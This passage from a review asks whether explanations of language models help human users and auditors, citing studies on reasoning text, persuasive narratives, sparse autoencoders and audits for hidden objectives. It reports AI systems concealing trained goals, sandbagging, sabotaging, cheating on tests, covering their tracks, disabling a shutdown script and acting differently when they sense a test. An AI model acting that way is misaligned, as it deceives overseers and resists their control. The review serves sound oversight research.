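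The model judges' much larger gains may partly reflect the scoring. The judges could decline to guess, while people had to guess every time. Refusals presumably counted as wrong answers, because on one type of question the weaker judge started at 40.5 per cent accuracy, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing on yes-or-no questions. If so, an explanation could raise a judge's score just by making it willing to guess. On the questions that people also answered, the model judge agreed with them only about 60 per cent of the time, so its gains are a poor estimate of theirs.

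### Finding mistakes in reasoning text

People may also read reasoning text to check an answer rather than to predict how the model would answer another question. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested six formats on 50 participants. GPT-5 solved arithmetic, logic and factual problems in each format, and the researchers put a single mistake into some of the solutions. Participants said whether a solution contained a mistake and, if so, where. A false alarm is a report of a mistake in a correct solution.

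| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms | Found the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Simple step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Reasoning behind the most common of several answers | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then the solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

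Participants most often chose the series of smaller problems as the best format for finding errors, but it was among the worst and produced the most false alarms. Simple step-by-step reasoning worked best.

The exact order of the formats is uncertain. Each participant saw each format only once in this task, so the 7.7 per cent represents at most three people. For the factual problems, the researchers could insert mistakes into only two of the formats, so people didn't face the same mix of problems in every format. Participants also saw all six solutions to the same problem, and could have spotted a mistake by noticing that one solution differed from the others, which someone with a single answer from a chatbot can't do.

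A perfect score on this test wouldn't show that a person understands GPT-5, because the researchers inserted the mistakes themselves and a reader can find a wrong sum without knowing anything about the model. In Fok and Weld's terms, the reasoning text is useful here because it lets people verify the answer.

### Confidence without accuracy

Turning a heatmap's numbers into prose may make them easier to read without making them more useful. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) studied a program that forecasts a household's weekly electricity consumption. SHAP scored how much each input, such as the previous week's consumption, raised or lowered the forecast. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the scores into short narratives and also acted as judges in five tasks. The judges always had the scores, so the comparison shows what the prose added.

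| The judge's task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off the forecast was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how a changed input would move the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error of a new forecast after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise that a forecast is unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

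Only the last difference was statistically significant. For that task, the researchers had falsified the past consumption figures to be wrong for the season, with low figures in winter and high ones in summer. The narratives correctly described how these figures had affected the forecast, but presented the figures as sensible. For normal forecasts, the narratives made the judges slightly more likely to call the forecast reliable, which was correct. The narratives seem to have made the judges more trusting in general, which did harm when the data were bad.

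In the second experiment, some judges saw a narrative about a different week. They were right 45.8 per cent of the time, and their average confidence was 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.95 with the correct narrative and 3.81 with none. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raises confidence, whatever its content. But only the correct narrative raised confidence significantly, and the rise with the wrong narrative just missed significance (p = 0.051). The judges were also language models, and the confidence they reported may not change as a person's would.

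*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split between reliance and accuracy in an experiment with 320 people. Participants judged whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three groups also saw a reason GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

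None of the styles significantly changed how often people were right, but the narratives made people follow the prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive versions also made it harder to tell right predictions from wrong ones. GPT-4o could write a persuasive case for both right and wrong predictions because the instructions changed only the style of the argument, not how sure the model had to be.

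## Do explanations of a model's internal parts help people who check it?

A language model can write a convincing reason for a wrong answer, so an auditor may want to look at the computations behind the text. Mechanistic interpretability studies those computations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as finding mechanisms, sets of parts whose organised activity produces a behaviour. The paper classes the results as explanations for researchers rather than for the public.

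Explanations of a model's internal parts start with what a part, such as a single unit, responds to. An auditor usually asks about the model's behaviour, such as whether it will do harm. Someone can know exactly what a unit responds to and still have no idea whether the model is dangerous.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

For each input, every unit in a network outputs a number, its activation. Early work on image classifiers suggested that single units might stand for simple things such as "red" or "vertical edge". Units in language models are usually harder to interpret. A common explanation, summarised in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), is that a model represents more features than it has units, so the features overlap and each unit helps represent many of them.

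A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It takes the list of activations at one point in the model, x, and rebuilds it approximately as a sum:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Each d is a pattern of activations that the autoencoder learned in training, and the z in front of it measures how strongly that pattern is present. There are far more patterns than units, but only a few of the z values can be nonzero at once. The autoencoder in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026), for example, has 82,944 patterns and uses 64 at a time. Researchers call the patterns features and hope that each has a single meaning.

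A person or a language model labels the autoencoder's features based on the texts that activate each one most strongly. Researchers can then test whether a label predicts the feature's activation on other texts, as *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes.

The features an autoencoder produces depend partly on how researchers set it up. One version might have a single feature for snow, while another might have separate features for falling snow and snow on the ground. Williams and colleagues would judge each way of dividing the network by how well it helps researchers understand, predict and change the model for a given purpose, and they argue that neither has to be the one true division.

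### From a part to a behaviour

Suppose an auditor of the wolf classifier finds a unit with the label "snow". To conclude that the classifier will mislabel huskies in winter, the auditor has to establish several more things:

1. The label is right. The unit responds to snow in general, and not just in the few photos that activate it most.
2. The unit affects the output. Switching it off changes the label from "wolf" to "husky".
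3. The effect occurs in the photos that the classifier will meet in use.
4. No other part of the network cancels the effect.

Even then, whether the mistake is harmful depends on what people use the classifier for. The fourth step is harder if the auditor wants to show that the classifier is safe, because they have to rule out every other way the classifier could make the same mistake.

The second step is an intervention in Woodward's sense. Researchers switch off or strengthen parts of the model and watch what it does. Williams and colleagues therefore reject the idea that studying mechanisms is an alternative to studying behaviour. Behaviour shows what needs explaining, and unusual failures can help researchers choose between possible mechanisms.

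### Images that activate a unit

Three older experiments tested whether people could learn what a unit in an image classifier responds to. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared feature visualisations with real photos that activate the unit strongly. A feature visualisation is an artificial image that a program adjusts until it activates the unit as strongly as possible.

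Participants studied pictures of one kind, artificial images or real photos, and then chose which of two new photos would activate the unit more. They were right 82 per cent of the time with the artificial images and 92 per cent with the real photos, while guessing would have given 50 per cent. The researchers had included the real photos only as a baseline. This first experiment had ten participants, but a second, with 23, gave the same result. People who knew about such networks did no better than people who didn't.

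Predicting the effect of a change was much harder. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) covered part of a photo with a square in one of two places and asked people which version would activate the unit more. People were right 60 per cent of the time from the photo alone, 67 per cent with artificial images to study and 66 to 67 per cent with the alternatives, so the pictures added only about 7 percentage points.

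In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the easier test on 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. With real photos, people were right about 80 per cent of the time. Units in larger networks, or in networks trained on more data, were no easier to understand.

That test used the photos that activated each unit most and least. With two of the networks, the researchers also tried slightly less extreme photos, at the 99th percentile of the unit's activation. Accuracy fell sharply, and with artificial images it fell almost to chance. People had learned what activates a unit most, but this told them little about how it responds to ordinary photos. An auditor needs to know that too, because the classifier will mostly process ordinary photos.

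### Deciding what a model was trained on

Guo and colleagues applied their measure of an explanation's value to a small audit of language models. They trained one model on toxic online comments and another on comments that weren't toxic. Auditors saw a text and one model's continuation of it, and had to decide whether that model had been trained on toxic comments. Some also saw labels for the one to five most important autoencoder features.

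Three features gave an ideal reasoner about 96 per cent of the value it could get from all the available information. The actual judge gained far less.

| Features shown | Gain in the judge's accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The judge was a language model, Qwen3-14B, standing in for people, so the experiment doesn't show how much a human auditor would gain. Guo and colleagues conclude that the judge failed to extract much of the information and suggest that training might help.

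The comparison also put the judge at a disadvantage. Unlike the ideal reasoner, it had only the labels and its own guesses about what they implied. In its instructions, the researchers also asked whether the model was "toxic/harmful" and mentioned training only as something to consider. A model trained on toxic comments can still continue a polite text politely. Calling that model harmless would have been a reasonable answer to the question, but the researchers would have marked it wrong.

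### Searching a model for a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams of human auditors to find it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing what the developers wanted. Three of the teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

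Other exercises have had mixed results. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that auditors couldn't reliably identify models that hid their abilities in tests, and that tools for reading internal activity were promising but hard to trust. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an AI agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag either of two harmless ones. The three models had not been trained in concealment, which presumably made them easier to catch.

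The number of models that auditors identify doesn't show how much they learned from a model's internal activity and how much from talking to it. To find out, researchers have to compare tools on the same models. But people can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor.

The study used 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to admit it. An agent could always talk to the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour.

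The agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent without looking inside the model under investigation. The tool used another language model to write many varied texts for that model to continue. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any type of model.

Whether the internal tools helped, as a group, depended on how the researchers had trained the models. When the models had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and had the weaker of two kinds of training in concealment, the tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. When the models had learned it from example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34 per cent. With the stronger training in concealment, the agent did slightly worse with internal tools than without them.

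Autoencoder features did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts through conversation alone and in 8 of 16 when it also had the features, some of which concerned AI governance and criticism of government. But three other tools each led to 14 or 15 successes, and two of them didn't use the model's internals.

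In another case, the agent had a useful feature but didn't follow it up. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of working out which inputs would reveal the cheating.

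A human expert might have made that connection. Sheshadri and colleagues also expect that more capable agents may use such tools better. They implanted each behaviour through narrow training, and they caution that behaviour implanted this way may leave clearer traces inside a model than behaviour that develops in other ways.

### Describing internal activity in sentences

A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, describes a model's activations in sentences instead of a list of features. It has two parts. One turns an activation h into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild h from the description alone. As *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) sets out, training adjusts both parts to increase

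cos(rebuilt h, h),

which is 1 when the rebuilt activation points in exactly the same direction as the original.

These descriptions can address an auditor's question much more directly. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that developers commonly use them when auditing models before release. In one Anthropic audit, a model exploited a weakness and then cleaned up after itself. According to the descriptions, the cleanup was an attempt to avoid detection.

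It is hard to know whether such a description is true. A high score shows that the description contains enough information to rebuild the activation, but some of its statements may still be false. If the second part of the autoencoder ignores a false detail, that detail does not lower the score. The experiments with written explanations suggest that a fluent sentence about a model's intentions may also be more persuasive than a list of features.

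*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* proposes tests that resemble an auditor's work. One checks whether descriptions of a model's activations show that a misleading hint caused an error. Another checks whether they reveal that the model internally represents a statement as something it has made up. Researchers know the right answers in these tests, so they can measure whether a description would help an auditor, not only how well the activation can be rebuilt from it.

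### Judging the research by concrete tasks

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team argued for this kind of testing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer entire networks, and it recommended choosing a concrete task that stands in for a larger safety goal and trying the simplest methods first.

The team drew this lesson largely from its own work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, it had judged them by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a small number of features. The scores improved, but it was unclear what a smaller error meant for anyone who wanted to use the features. Testing the autoencoders on concrete tasks was more informative. For example, the team had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false. It concluded that autoencoders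 are good for discovering things nobody was looking for, but that someone who already knows what to look for should collect examples and study those.

Looking inside the model is sometimes unnecessary. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, researchers read its reasoning text and suspected that conflicting instructions were the cause. They added an instruction that shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied. Because reasoning text can be misleading, this result is better evidence for their explanation than the text itself.

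In another case, an internal tool was essential but explained very little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Autoencoder features did no better than this simpler method. The auditors still learned about the model by watching its behaviour, but the internal change made the tests more realistic.

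Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argues for full understanding of a model's internals in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares testing a model from outside to looking for a bug in a program by printing a few values at a time. A debugger, which shows the program's internal state, can immediately reveal that the programmer's assumptions were wrong. Gao expects internal understanding to matter most when different explanations predict the same behaviour, as they might if a model were hiding its aims.

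AuditBench offers little support for this so far. On the hardest models to audit, no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. But Gao's argument is about a much fuller understanding than current tools provide, so these results don't refute it.

Gao also argues that future AI systems will probably be very different from current ones. A safety method that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning, while people who understand why it works have a better chance of seeing which changes would break it. Gao accepts that the research needs measurable progress, and points to work on circuits, which are small sets of parts that together produce a behaviour. A circuit described in 2022 had more than two dozen large components. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen much smaller components, although it had to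 train special models to do so.

One reader replied that nobody could hold all the details of an AI system in their head. Even to answer a single question with certainty, a person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network undermined the answer. An auditor faces the same difficulty when trying to prove a model safe. The reader still wanted some researchers to pursue the ambitious approach, because it might produce new tools and apply better to future systems.

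The two camps disagree more about how long to pursue understanding without a test than about whether it is valuable. A critic of the DeepMind team objected that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their work would be good for. The team grants that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. The team recommends exploring freely for a limited time, often about two weeks, and then checking whether the findings help with a concrete task.

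Basic findings have sometimes proved useful later. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts cites the discovery of induction heads, which are parts of language models that continue repeated patterns. He says this discovery led to better designs for another kind of model. That helped people who build models, but an auditor needs to know what a particular model will do.
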